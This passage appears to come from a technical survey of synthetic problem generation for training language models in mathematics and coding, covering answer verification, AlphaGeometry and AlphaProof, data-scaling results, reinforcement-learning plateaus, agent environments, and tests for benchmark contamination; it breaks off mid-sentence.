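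Fine-tuning requires a written solution to each new problem, whereas reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards requires an answer that a verifier can check. The model writes its own solutions, and its several attempts at each problem serve much the same purpose as extra written ones. The rewriting instructions in *AgenticMath* (2025) therefore require each new problem to have one specific answer. They tell the model to identify the field, the theorems involved and the difficulty on a scale of one to five, then raise the complexity in at least three ways. One way is to make each step depend on the result of the one before, as in the table, where finding what Natalia has left requires her takings, which require her total sales. Other recent systems, such as *Socratic-Zero* (2025), have a teacher model write problems aimed at the mistakes the solver has just made.

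### Finding and checking the new answers

The safest way to get the answer to a new problem is to compute it. For problems with altered numbers, *Laying the Foundation First?* (2024) describes a procedure that extracts the numbers in the question and the results in the solution, works out how each result follows from earlier numbers, replaces the question's numbers with random ones and recalculates the results. In Natalia's problem, the question contains 48, and the solution calculates 24 = 48 / 2 and 72 = 48 + 24. Changing 48 to 250 changes these results to 125 and 375.

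This can produce a problem that makes no sense, even though the calculation is correct. If April's sales become 47, for example, Natalia sells 23.5 clips in May. The procedure can also miss a number, so that the solution still uses an old value. Chen and colleagues found both faults in GSM-HARD, a benchmark that replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with larger ones. Of the first 50 problems that their model got wrong, 25 had wrong reference answers. The model's apparent weakness with large numbers was therefore partly due to errors in the benchmark.

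Their own generator takes the most common solution to a problem, written as a program, puts in new numbers and runs it. If the program crashes or gives a negative answer, the generator tries other numbers, up to 50 times. It then runs all the other stored solutions with the same numbers and accepts the new problem only if their answers agree.

For Natalia's problem, one program might compute a + a/2, another a × 3/2 and a third 3 × (a/2). If a is 250, all three give 375. If a is 47 and division rounds down, they give 70, 70 and 69, so the generator rejects the problem. With ordinary division they all give 70.5, so a check for agreement alone would accept a problem whose answer includes half a clip. The check catches mistakes that only some of the programs make, but not an assumption built into all of them.

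Recalculation works only if the method of solution stays the same. When a condition is new, developers often fall back on the kind of vote that Moshkov and colleagues used. If M attempts produce various answers, the estimated chance that a given answer is right is the share of attempts that reached it:

P(answer) = (number of attempts ending in that answer) / M.

More attempts make the estimate steadier, but the vote soon stops getting more accurate, because voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time.

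Two refinements are meant to get past this limit. WizardMath trains a second model to judge each step of a solution, then weights each solution's vote by its score. It does this when answering test questions, but the same calculation could label training problems. Suppose three attempts end in 60 with scores of 0.2 each, and two end in 72 with scores of 0.9 each. A simple vote picks 60, but the weighted vote picks 72, by 1.8 to 0.6. The gain depends on how accurate the judge is, and WizardMath's judge was trained on GPT-4's assessments of each step, so it may miss the same errors as GPT-4.

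The other refinement, in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, reuses the reversed question to check a proposed answer. The model is given Natalia's problem with the 48 hidden and a proposed total filled in, and has to find the missing number. A total of 72 gives 48, which matches the original problem, while a total of 96 gives 64, which contradicts it. The check would miss an error the model makes in both directions, such as misreading "half as many", but would probably catch a slip in arithmetic.

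Some wrong solutions get through, and how much harm they do depends on the model's other training data. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 7,473 wrong solutions, it reached 43.6% accuracy, slightly higher than the 41.6% from fine-tuning on the original solutions. The same number of correct new solutions gave 52.2%. One wrong solution, about a hamburger-eating contest, had mostly sound reasoning. It divided 84 ounces by four to find that last year's winner ate 21 hamburgers, but left out the one more that Tonya has to eat to win. In Chen and colleagues' larger set, leaving in the wrong solutions added about 37,000 examples but lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 71.7%.

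### Turning coding problems into environments

The original solution to a programming problem can compute the right output for any new input. *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses this to turn coding problems into tasks for agents. A language model splits the solution into small functions, which become tools. The agent then solves one case by calling the tools in a sensible order, instead of writing a program.

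In one of their examples, the original problem is to find the number closest to K in a sorted list. The environment hides the list 2, 5, 9, 14, 20. The agent's first call reveals that the list has five items and that K is 8. The agent then looks up the third item (9), the first (2) and the second (5). Since 9 is one away from 8, it submits 9 and earns a reward of 1. Each new list gives a new case. The same treatment would turn Natalia's problem into a search through monthly records.

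Du and colleagues check that each environment compiles and runs within limits on time and memory, and that its tools are sufficient to solve the problem. To test the tools, they take the original solution as correct and use it to produce the expected output for each test input. A language model then writes ten programs that use only the tools, and Du and colleagues keep the environment if at least one program passes every test. This shows that the environment can be solved, but the expected outputs could still be wrong if the original solution is wrong.

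They then remove cases that need fewer than 10 or more than 256 tool calls, environments with fewer than four different tools, and cases that a mid-sized model solves more than once in four attempts. The worked example, with three tools and five calls, would fail this filter. About 13,000 environments remain, with more than 80,000 cases that take 44 calls on average to solve. A model that scored 30.1% on new environments of the same kind before training scored 75.0% after training on the unfiltered set and 81.0% after training on the filtered one.

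Reinforcement learning also did better than older methods. When Du and colleagues instead fine-tuned the same model on 10,000 recorded solutions, it reached 65.6% with solutions taken from the checking programs and 75.0% with successful attempts by a stronger model. A remaining problem is that models that reason at length sometimes stop using the tools once they have all the data, and work out the answer without them. For these models, Du and colleagues generated cases that are harder to solve by reasoning alone.

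### Generating theorems from random diagrams

All these methods start with problems written by people or language models. In a formal system, where a program can apply every rule and check every step, a developer can generate problems without starting from existing ones. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* for AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in plane geometry. Very few geometry proofs existed in a form that a computer could read, so they generated their own.

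A program first builds a random diagram by adding points and lines one at a time, each defined by the objects already there, which prevents contradictions. One diagram might contain a triangle ABC with AB equal to AC, and a point D halfway between B and C. A second program, the symbolic engine, then derives everything that follows from the diagram, using geometric rules and algebra on angles, ratios and distances. Among other things, it finds that triangles ABD and ACD have three matching sides, so the angles at B and C are equal.

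The engine traces each fact back through its own steps to find which parts of the diagram the proof needed. Removing the rest leaves a theorem with a proof. The theorem that the angles at B and C are equal mentions only the triangle and its two equal sides, but the proof also uses D, the midpoint of BC. Trinh and colleagues move the definition of D out of the theorem and into the proof, so a model trained on this example learns that drawing the midpoint can be a useful step. Mathematicians call such additions auxiliary constructions, and they are hard to find because there are infinitely many things one could draw. The engine cannot come up with them itself.

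Trinh and colleagues ran the generator on 100,000 processors for three days. It produced about 500 million examples, and removing duplicates left 100 million, of which 9 million contained an auxiliary construction. Most of the proofs were simple, and only about 0.05% were longer than the average proof that AlphaGeometry needed for its test problems. None of the 30 test problems, which came from the International Mathematical Olympiad, appeared in the set.

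AlphaGeometry trained its model only on these proofs. When the engine gets stuck on a problem, the model suggests a construction and the engine tries again. The engine alone solved 14 of the 30 test problems, and the engine and model together solved 25. With a fifth of the training data they solved 21, so the other 80 million theorems raised the total by four.

The synthetic data deserves less credit than the jump from 14 to 25 suggests. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) combined similar deduction with Wu's method, an older algebraic technique that doesn't learn from data. The combination solved 21 of the 30 problems on a laptop, with five minutes per problem. Adding Wu's method to AlphaGeometry's results brought the total to 27, because the two approaches solve partly different problems.

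DeepMind was using a second version of AlphaGeometry by the 2024 Olympiad and published the details in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers doubled the size of the random diagrams and trained on about 300 million theorems, half of them with auxiliary constructions, up from 9% in the first version. Larger diagrams required a faster way to remove unnecessary points. The first version tried removing every possible subset, which for 20 points means more than a million checks, while the new one tries removing one point at a time, which takes 20. The generator also produces a new type of theorem about moving points, for example that one point stays on a fixed circle as another slides along a line.

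AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of the 50 Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 27 for its predecessor and 16 for its own engine alone. The improvement also reflects a better engine, a larger model and a new search method, so we can't tell from it how much the extra training theorems helped. Six of the eight failures were problems that the system's formal language cannot express, such as those with inequalities, and the generator cannot produce training theorems of those kinds either.

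The number of theorems matters less than it may seem. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) mentions a rival system, TongGeometry, that extracted 6 billion problems from more than 100 million diagrams. TongGeometry and AlphaGeometry2 both solved all 30 of the original problems. TongGeometry uses existing human problems as a guide, which probably brings its theorems closer to contest problems. Chervonyi and colleagues used only random diagrams to avoid contamination.

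### Translating problems into a formal language

Other branches of mathematics have no engine that can derive everything from a random starting point, so DeepMind used a different method for AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a version of Gemini, Google's language model, translated about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Each problem has several translations, which raises the chance that at least one is correct.

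Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand to train the translator, and Gemini expanded these to about 7,000 examples. The translator then practised on problems that already had an expert translation, while a fast version of AlphaProof tried to prove that each new translation was equivalent to the expert's. Adding the translations it proved equivalent brought the total to about 70,000 examples. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, the final translator got 60% right at the first attempt, ranging from 81.3% in algebra to 33.3% in combinatorics. Many of the 80 million statements may therefore differ from the problems they came from.

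Translation errors matter surprisingly little when training a prover. For example, the original claim might be that whenever May's sales are exactly half of April's, Natalia's total is a multiple of three. A careless translation might drop "exactly" and assert that a + a/2 is a multiple of three for every whole number a. Lean rounds division of whole numbers down, so for a = 47 the sum is 47 + 23 = 70, and the statement is false. It is still a valid exercise, because AlphaProof can disprove it with that one example. During training, AlphaProof tries at random to prove or disprove each statement, and Lean checks the result either way. A wrong translation therefore only gives AlphaProof a different problem from the one intended, whereas a wrong answer in GSM-HARD misleads whoever relies on it.

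Learning to disprove statements helped AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for one problem, 98% for another and 7% for a third, then proved the right answers to all three. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem, and together the systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores working in ordinary language. A formal system is therefore no longer necessary for this contest, though it remains the most reliable way to check a proof.

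Hubert and colleagues estimate that the translations took about 100,000 days of computing on one of Google's specialised AI chips, compared with 80,000 for the main phase of reinforcement learning. A developer with enough computing power can make enormous numbers of problems, but making them may take more computing than training on them.

AlphaProof also makes new problems from a single theorem that it has failed to prove. Gemini writes variants of the theorem, including simpler cases, generalisations, and intermediate results that a proof might use. A program adds more by systematically changing the assumptions or the conclusion. The most promising variants become starting points for further rounds, up to 15 in all. This produces hundreds of thousands of statements about one theorem. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on them until it solves the original or runs out of time. The variants must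 be valid Lean but don't have to be true, because Lean checks any proof or disproof.

On past Olympiad problems outside geometry, AlphaProof solved 43.7% with 12 chip-hours of search per problem, and 58.3% with up to 500 chip-days of this extra training. The extra practice and the extra computing both contributed to the gain. All three of AlphaProof's proofs at the 2024 Olympiad came from this method, after two to three days of training on each problem.

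## How much benchmark scores rise with more problems

*MuggleMath*, the 2023 project that made five kinds of change to each problem, measured how many generated problems are worth adding for school arithmetic. Its researchers, at Alibaba and the University of Science and Technology of China, started with the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K. GPT-3.5 wrote five new versions of each, 37,365 in all, and GPT-4 solved them. The researchers deleted solutions that ran too long or never reached an answer, which left about 30,000. They ran this process three times, and in one round GPT-4 wrote the problems instead of GPT-3.5.

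### A law for school arithmetic

The researchers fine-tuned several versions of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. LLaMA-2 with seven billion parameters solved 41.6% of the GSM8K test after training on the original problems, and 57.0% after training on those plus the first 30,000 new ones. Between 13,000 and 97,000 examples, its accuracy closely followed the curve

y = 9.8 × ln(x) + 21.3,

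where y is the accuracy in percent, x is the number of training examples in thousands and ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling x always adds 0.69 to its logarithm, so every doubling is worth 9.8 × 0.69, or 6.8 points. The researchers checked the curve against two amounts of data that they had not used to fit it. For 17,000 examples it predicted 49.2% and the model scored 50.0%. For 104,000 it predicted 67.0% and the model scored 66.7%.

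Suppose a developer has the 37,500 examples that exist after the first round and keeps doubling them.

| Training examples | New examples needed | Accuracy predicted by the law |
|---|---|---|
| 37,500 | | 56.8% |
| 75,000 | 37,500 | 63.6% |
| 150,000 | 75,000 | 70.4% |
| 300,000 | 150,000 | 77.2% |
| 600,000 | 300,000 | 84.0% |
| 1,200,000 | 600,000 | 90.8% |
| 2,400,000 | 1,200,000 | 97.6% |
| 4,800,000 | 2,400,000 | 104.4% |

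Each row gains the same 6.8 points but needs twice as many new problems as the row before. The last row is impossible because the law reaches 100% at about 3.1 million examples. As the researchers point out, the real curve has to flatten before then. They had no data beyond 104,000 examples, so everything from the third row down is extrapolation.

Gains seem to shrink well before scores approach their maximum. Stronger models gained less from each doubling of the number of problems. LLaMA-2 with 13 billion parameters gained 5.3 points, compared with 7.4 for the older and weaker LLaMA with seven billion. *CogAtom* (2025) reports a similar pattern on a much larger scale. When the training set for a model already specialised in mathematics grew from 300,000 to 1.6 million synthetic problems, its score on AIME, a difficult American school competition, rose from 27% to 33%, or about 2.5 points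 per doubling. Its GSM8K score rose by only 1.5 points in total, probably because it could already solve most of those problems. In *MathAgent* (2026), which used a model of the same size and different synthetic problems, scores on all three tests peaked at about 100,000 examples.

The law also assumes that new examples are as good as the old ones. When GPT-3.5 wrote the solutions instead of GPT-4, about 25,000 new examples brought LLaMA-2 to only 46.7%, compared with 56.6% for a similar number solved by GPT-4. By the law, a developer would need nearly three times as much data to close that gap. Which of the two models wrote the problems made no significant difference. With good solutions, the synthetic problems were about as useful as human ones, judging by an earlier estimate that doubling the human-written examples adds 6.6 points for the same model.

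Gains from adding solutions to the same problems stopped sooner than gains from adding problems. The two seven-billion-parameter models stopped improving after three solutions per new problem, while the larger model kept improving slowly up to five.

### The gain on harder mathematics

*MuggleMath* then tested whether this arithmetic practice helped with MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems. It fine-tuned models on the school problems, then on the MATH training set, and evaluated them on 500 MATH test problems.

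| Training before the MATH problems | LLaMA-2, 7 billion | LLaMA-2, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Original GSM8K problems | 6.0% | 9.4% |
| Original problems and one round of new ones | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| Original problems and three rounds, with extra solutions | 8.4% | 9.4% |

One percentage point here is five problems, so small differences mean little. The larger model's gain from practising arithmetic came entirely from the 7,473 original problems, and later rounds added nothing. The smaller model reached 8.4%, but fell back to 6.0% with still more solutions in its training set. The same data had raised the larger model's GSM8K score from 50.0% to 74.0%.

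The researchers examined the model's embeddings to look for a reason. The new school problems occupied the same region as the original ones, and only a small part of MATH overlapped with it. The small overlap fits the results, although the gain was also minimal in prealgebra, where the two sets do overlap. GSM8K and MATH also differ in the style of their solutions and the knowledge they require.

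Transfer in the other direction was little better. The researchers expanded the 7,500 MATH training problems to 300,000 examples, with five variations of each problem and eight solutions to each variation. Accuracy on MATH rose from 6.5% to 23.1%, but accuracy on GSM8K fluctuated and rose only from 40.3% to 45.4%. Training on just 30,000 new school problems would have raised it to about 58%.

The MATH curve also unexpectedly steepened with more data. Each doubling added 1.7 points up to 37,500 examples and 4.4 points beyond 82,500. A developer who had stopped at 37,500 would have concluded that more data hardly helped, so a flat stretch does not always mean the gains are over.

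Training on the expanded GSM8K set did improve results on other collections of short arithmetic word problems. A model trained on it solved 70.9% of the problems in SVAMP and 89.8% of those in MAWPS, compared with 31.9% and 60.0% for a model trained on the original problems. The researchers suggest that these collections are not very different from GSM8K. These results therefore belong to the second of the five levels of success, new problems of the same kind, while MATH tests the fourth, other tasks in the same field. The models were weak at mathematics by current standards, so the scores are out of date, but the study is a clear example of a large gain on one kind of problem that barely carried over to a related kind.

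### An early plateau in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can stop benefiting from extra problems even sooner. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B on two collections of real programming problems, one of 25,000 and one of 81,000. With each collection, the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, rose early and then levelled off, and the larger collection brought no proportional gain.

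They link the plateau to a loss of variety in the model's attempts. As training proceeds, the model settles on a few ways of answering and is less likely to find a new one. Easy problems supply most of the early rewards and reduce this variety. The hardest problems, which the model never solves, only waste compute.

Sancaktar and colleagues then generated 20,000 problems with a method that adjusts the difficulty as it goes. A teacher model receives a fragment of code and writes a programming task inspired by it. A student model, which is the same model set to reason less, tries the task 32 times. The teacher then receives the pass rate and some right and wrong solutions, and rewrites the task. It makes the task harder if the student succeeded in more than, say, 65% of its attempts, and easier if the student never succeeded. Each fragment goes through six rounds.

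In one of their examples, the teacher first set the task of counting the combinations of dice, each showing 2 to 6, that add up to a given total. For a total of 6 there are four: 6, 2 + 4, 3 + 3 and 2 + 2 + 2. The student solved this in seven of eight attempts. The teacher then limited the number of dice. With at most two dice, 2 + 2 + 2 is no longer allowed, so the program has to track the number of dice as well as the total. The pass rate fell to 25%. Rewriting in rounds also produced about four times as many usable problems as writing the same number of problems independently.

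Sancaktar and colleagues added the 20,000 synthetic problems to the 25,000 real ones without increasing the total amount of training, so each problem appeared less often. LiveCodeBench scores rose faster and more steadily than with the real problems alone for Qwen3-8B, Llama3.1-8B and the larger Qwen2.5-32B. For Qwen3-8B, training on the mixture of 45,000 problems also gave higher scores than training on the 81,000 real ones on every part of the benchmark except the medium-difficulty problems. The report gives these results as curves over the course of training, without final scores, so the size of the gains is hard to judge.

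The training did not include mathematics, and its effect there was mixed. Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B improved on MATH and AIME problems, while Qwen3-8B stayed level or slipped slightly. Sancaktar and colleagues think the synthetic problems helped by adding variety, since they ask the model to work out a program from example inputs and outputs, unlike the usual contest format. Difficulty may also have mattered, because the filter kept any problem the student solved between 1% and 97% of the time, and most of these were easy. When Qwen3-8B trained on synthetic problems alone, it did better on the easy part of LiveCodeBench and worse on the medium part.

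### Problems that stay out of reach

Scores can also plateau because training fails to teach a model to solve some problems reliably. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) tracked performance on individual mathematics problems during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They focused on problems that a model initially solved in fewer than 10% of its attempts. They classed a problem as unlearnable if the model answered it correctly at least once during training but still had a pass rate below 10% when its overall progress had stopped.

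| Model | Learned | Unlearnable | No right answer during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because the first two columns count only problems that were in the same group in three separate training runs. Among the hard problems that the models sometimes solved, roughly half never improved.

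The unlearnable problems did not improve even when Chen, He and Zhao arranged for every group of eight attempts to contain exactly one right answer, reusing old ones where necessary, so a shortage of right answers does not explain the failure. A better clue was the direction in which training on each problem moves the model's parameters. Easy problems move them in similar directions, so practising one helps with the others. The directions for the unlearnable problems had little in common with those for the other problems or with one another.

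The models' reasoning on these problems was also poor. One problem was to find the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and x, y and z are not negative. The left side equals twice the larger of x + y and z, so both must be at most 4. The region is a prism with a triangular base of area 8 and a height of 4, so its volume is 32. The model instead described a flat square with some negative coordinates, gave its area as 256 and took an eighth of that, which is also 32. A verifier that checks only the final answer rewards this reasoning, even though it would fail on almost any other problem.

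Data augmentation hardly improved results on the unlearnable problems. For each one, GPT-5 wrote five similar problems and also broke it down into smaller ones, and a second model checked the answers. The model being trained learned the smaller problems quickly, but its results on the originals rose only slightly. That rise came late in training, after the score on separate test problems had stopped rising, so Chen, He and Zhao attribute it to memorisation.

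The experiment used small models and covered only mathematics. AlphaProof did prove Olympiad theorems after training on variants of them, but training on five similar problems with a check on the final answer is a much weaker treatment. Chen, He and Zhao suspect that the fault lies in what the model learned before reinforcement learning. They found that training on 20 billion more tokens (words or parts of words) brought the directions for hard problems closer to the rest, but did not test whether the model then learned those problems.

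### Generated data that fades or does harm

Instead of collecting problems, developers sometimes let a model generate its own training text. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026), Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues had small models write about five million tokens each with no instructions, then trained them on the result 40 times over. With the most random of the three settings, Qwen2.5-0.5B improved sharply on GSM8K at first, then drifted back towards its starting score, but its gains on two multiple-choice reasoning tests lasted. LLaMA-3.2-1B did not improve at mathematics and got much worse at programming.

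Qwen2.5-0.5B learned most from its own text, less from that of Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model of the same generation, and still less from that of the newer and more capable Qwen3-8B. More text from the same source brought little lasting benefit. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training strengthens abilities that a model already has but does not show, and does not reliably create new ones. That would explain why the gains run out, since a model's own text contains no information that is new to it.

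Generated data can also do harm if the labels are unreliable. Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *When Does Data Augmentation Help?*, worked on Fongbe, a language with about 2.3 million speakers, mostly in Benin. One task was to mark dates and the names of people, places and organisations, and the other was to label each word's part of speech. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 500 labelled sentences for each task.

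On the first task, the score, which penalises both missed names and false ones, fell from 84.17% to 82.36%. On the second, accuracy rose only slightly, from 85.42% to 85.75%. Each result is an average of only two runs, but the first task's score fell in both.

Adjovi and colleagues inspected 50 of the generated sentences for each task. Many sentences for both tasks had wrong accents. In Fongbe, accents mark tone and can change a word's meaning. About 30% of the sentences for the first task also marked the boundaries of names inconsistently, for example by labelling a word as the continuation of a place name with no labelled beginning. For the second task, more than 80% of the labels were plausible, since a misspelt noun is still a noun. A simple verifier would have caught some of the boundary errors by checking that every name has a beginning.

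### The depth and number of environments

A developer training an agent can add more recorded attempts in the same environments or build more environments. Pandya, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft compared the two in *Echoverse*. They built twelve practice environments, ten of them working imitations of applications such as email, online banking and accommodation booking. They fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter model on successful attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, checked against each application's database. The model's average score across fourteen test sets from these environments rose from 36.5% to 67.1%.

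Increasing the number of recorded attempts from 6,400 to 20,000 kept raising this average, but by less and less. The gains disappeared on real websites, where the score went from 54.8% to 55.6% on the WebVoyager benchmark and fell from 40.1% to 37.2% on Online-Mind2Web. Adding environments kept raising both the average and the WebVoyager score, which was highest with all twelve. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which also trained agents to use computers, found that adding environments and adding data each helped when the other was held fixed.

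Adding environments is only useful if each one works properly. Pandya and colleagues call an environment deep if it supports every sequence of steps that its tasks require and each sequence leaves a change that a program can check. They trained one model in shallow imitations of two real websites, with short, self-contained tasks, and another in deep imitations, where early choices affect later steps.

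| Website | Before training | Shallow imitation | Deep imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes (cooking) | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Hugging Face (AI models) | 48% | 48% | 65% |

They conclude that training in a shallow environment can be worse than no training. The drop on Allrecipes is weak evidence for this, because each test had only a few dozen tasks, so five points is one or two tasks. The difference on Hugging Face is more convincing, although the two training sets were similar in size but not exactly matched.

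A single fault can also spoil many tasks. On the imitation booking site, agents could not reliably set the number of guests, so some correct bookings never registered. Repairing this control raised agents' completion rate on the affected bookings from 48% to 78%. After two rounds of such repairs, a model trained in that environment scored 38.5%, up from 16.2%, though the test tasks had also changed.

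### What to vary first

A developer who has only a few thousand problems and a model that is weak at the skill should focus first on adding more problems. Doubling the set takes relatively few new problems at that stage, and it raised LLaMA-2's score by almost seven points. The developer can check whether more problems would still help by training once on half the set and once on all of it. If the second model is hardly better, another doubling probably won't help much, although the MATH results show that it occasionally can.

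Developers usually change difficulty next, because this requires only pass rates, which they need for GRPO anyway. The right difficulty depends on the training method. In fine-tuning, the model sees a written solution, so it can learn from problems it would never solve alone. In *MuggleMath*, new versions of problems with more than three steps helped LLaMA-2 much more than new versions of easier ones. After training on the full expanded set, the model's accuracy rose from 21% to 64% on the hardest third of test problems and from 55% to 73% on the easiest third. Small models may benefit less from hard problems. In *MathSmith* (2025), the advantage of very hard synthetic problems over ordinary training sets grew as the data increased from 50,000 to 200,000 examples. But models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters did slightly worse when trained on the hard problems than on the ordinary sets.

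In reinforcement learning, the model has to find a solution itself, so problems of medium difficulty work best. Sancaktar and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three sets of 3,036 problems each. Easy problems (pass rates of 81% to 91%) gave quick early gains. Medium problems (41% to 59%) did as well or better overall and prepared the model better for the harder parts of LiveCodeBench. Hard problems (5% to 16%) gave rewards so rarely that learning was slow. *SwS* (2025), a system that writes problems aimed at a model's weaknesses, keeps only those with pass rates between 25% and 75%, about 35% of the problems it generates.

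Training sets should still keep some easier problems, however. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) compared training sets with the same number of difficulty levels and the same share of the hardest problems. Sets that included simple problems led to substantially better results on the hardest ones. Sancaktar and colleagues also built 1,012 chains, each with an easy, a medium and a hard version of the same task, such as finding the angle between two compass bearings, then the smallest arc that covers a whole list of them. The chains helped the model solve more of the harder training problems but changed its benchmark scores only marginally.

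Evidence on whether diverse problems help is more divided. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), which tested this with just 50 training examples, training on ten problems with five solutions each worked about as well as training on 50 different problems. In *Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols* (2026), which covers reasoning about images as well as text, selecting problems by difficulty gave a score of 46.4 on one dataset. Two ways of balancing or restricting the topics gave 45.3, and combining difficulty with a topic restriction gave 44.4.

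A diverse set of problems seems to matter more when the developer wants the gain to extend beyond the training problems. Sancaktar and colleagues compared training on 20,000 problems from one environment with training on 5,000 from each of four. In the single environment, the model writes a program from examples of what it does. In the other three, it finds an input that produces a given output, predicts the output of a program, or finds an input that makes a test fail. Training on all four gave clearly better results in mathematics. In programming, it made the model slightly less likely to be right at the first attempt, but more likely to be right at least once in ten attempts.

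So a developer who only wants a higher score on the same kind of problem should adjust the difficulty before adding variety, while one who wants a broader skill should add new kinds of problem before adding more of the old kind. Training on the four environments took no more problems than training on one, but it did require building the other three.

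## Testing whether a model has memorised its answers

A higher benchmark score shows greater skill only if the model works out its answers. Removing test problems before training does not guarantee this, because reworded copies get past the filters, so a developer should also check the finished model. The easiest checks use the existing test, and the more demanding ones need new problems.

### Searching the training data

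A developer can search the training data again after training to count the test problems that remain in it. A match is direct evidence of contamination, but most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders can only look for copies on the public internet. *AgentSeal*, an audit of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, found 148 cases in which anyone could read the hidden test code in the original pull request. The auditors treat public copies as leads because they had not established which ones appeared before any model's training cutoff.

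Even when test problems are confirmed to be in a model's training data, they may not affect its score. The developers of Llemma, a mathematics model released with its training data, found a very small number of GSM8K problems in that data. But Zhang, Da and colleagues found in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) that the model's score was not inflated.

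Zhang and colleagues also tried a substitute for the search, which is to measure how probable a model finds the text of the test. For a problem of c characters made up of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, they calculate

(1/c) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ given x₁) + …].

A higher value means the text is more predictable to the model. Models with higher values on GSM8K tended to lose more points on new problems, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The lowest and highest values belonged to two versions of the same model, Mixtral-8x22B, whose scores were inflated by similar amounts. The measure is therefore a weak guide to how inflated any single model's score is.

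### Completing half a question

A more direct test of recall is to give the model the first part of a test question and see whether it can write the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with several benchmarks, including MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. One problem asks how many whole numbers n above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the first 40% of the text, which ends before 2²⁴ appears, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the missing words exactly and then gave the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, made up a different question about divisors.

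The table shows how often two models completed a question word for word from its first 60%.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (school competition) | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Llama's results show that the endings are hard to guess, and Qwen's zeros on the two newest sets show that it isn't generally good at guessing them. Minerva Math, which dates from 2022, shows that old benchmarks are not always contaminated. The questions must be cut early enough that a model can't easily guess the rest. With 80% of the text visible, Llama completed 17.8% of the MATH-500 questions, and Qwen completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, which came out after the model did.

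A high completion rate is strong evidence that the model trained on the test, but a low one is only weak evidence that it didn't, since a model that learned from reworded copies might not reproduce the original. A model that recalls a problem might also have been able to solve it without having seen it. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports a similar pattern in the newer Qwen3 models, which did well on partial questions from older sets and far worse on AIME 2025.

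Contamination of this kind can also lead researchers to mistake better recall for learning when they measure the value of extra training. Other researchers had reported that Qwen models improved on mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this on MATH-500, but Llama gained little or got worse. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic expressions of five or ten steps, and only correct rewards brought steady improvement. They conclude that random rewards had helped Qwen to retrieve memorised answers. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because evaluating long expressions is a different task from competition mathematics and they used a graded reward for it.

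Similar tests exist for other formats. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) tested models by giving them only the description of a software bug and asking which file contained it. The best result was 76% on the benchmark's tasks and 53% on projects outside it. Descriptions often hint at the file, so the 53% is a useful baseline. For multiple-choice tests, researchers can hide one option and ask the model to supply it. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all guessed the hidden option correctly much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated problems.

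### Writing fresh problems of equal difficulty

None of these tests measures how many points of the model's score come from recall. Measuring that requires new problems as hard as the old ones, and these are difficult to produce. Zhang and colleagues commissioned a new set of school arithmetic problems called GSM1k. Workers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with a specified number of steps, without help from language models. Other workers then solved each problem without seeing the intended solution, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a final quality check. The team kept 1,205 of them, chosen so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

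They checked the match in three ways:

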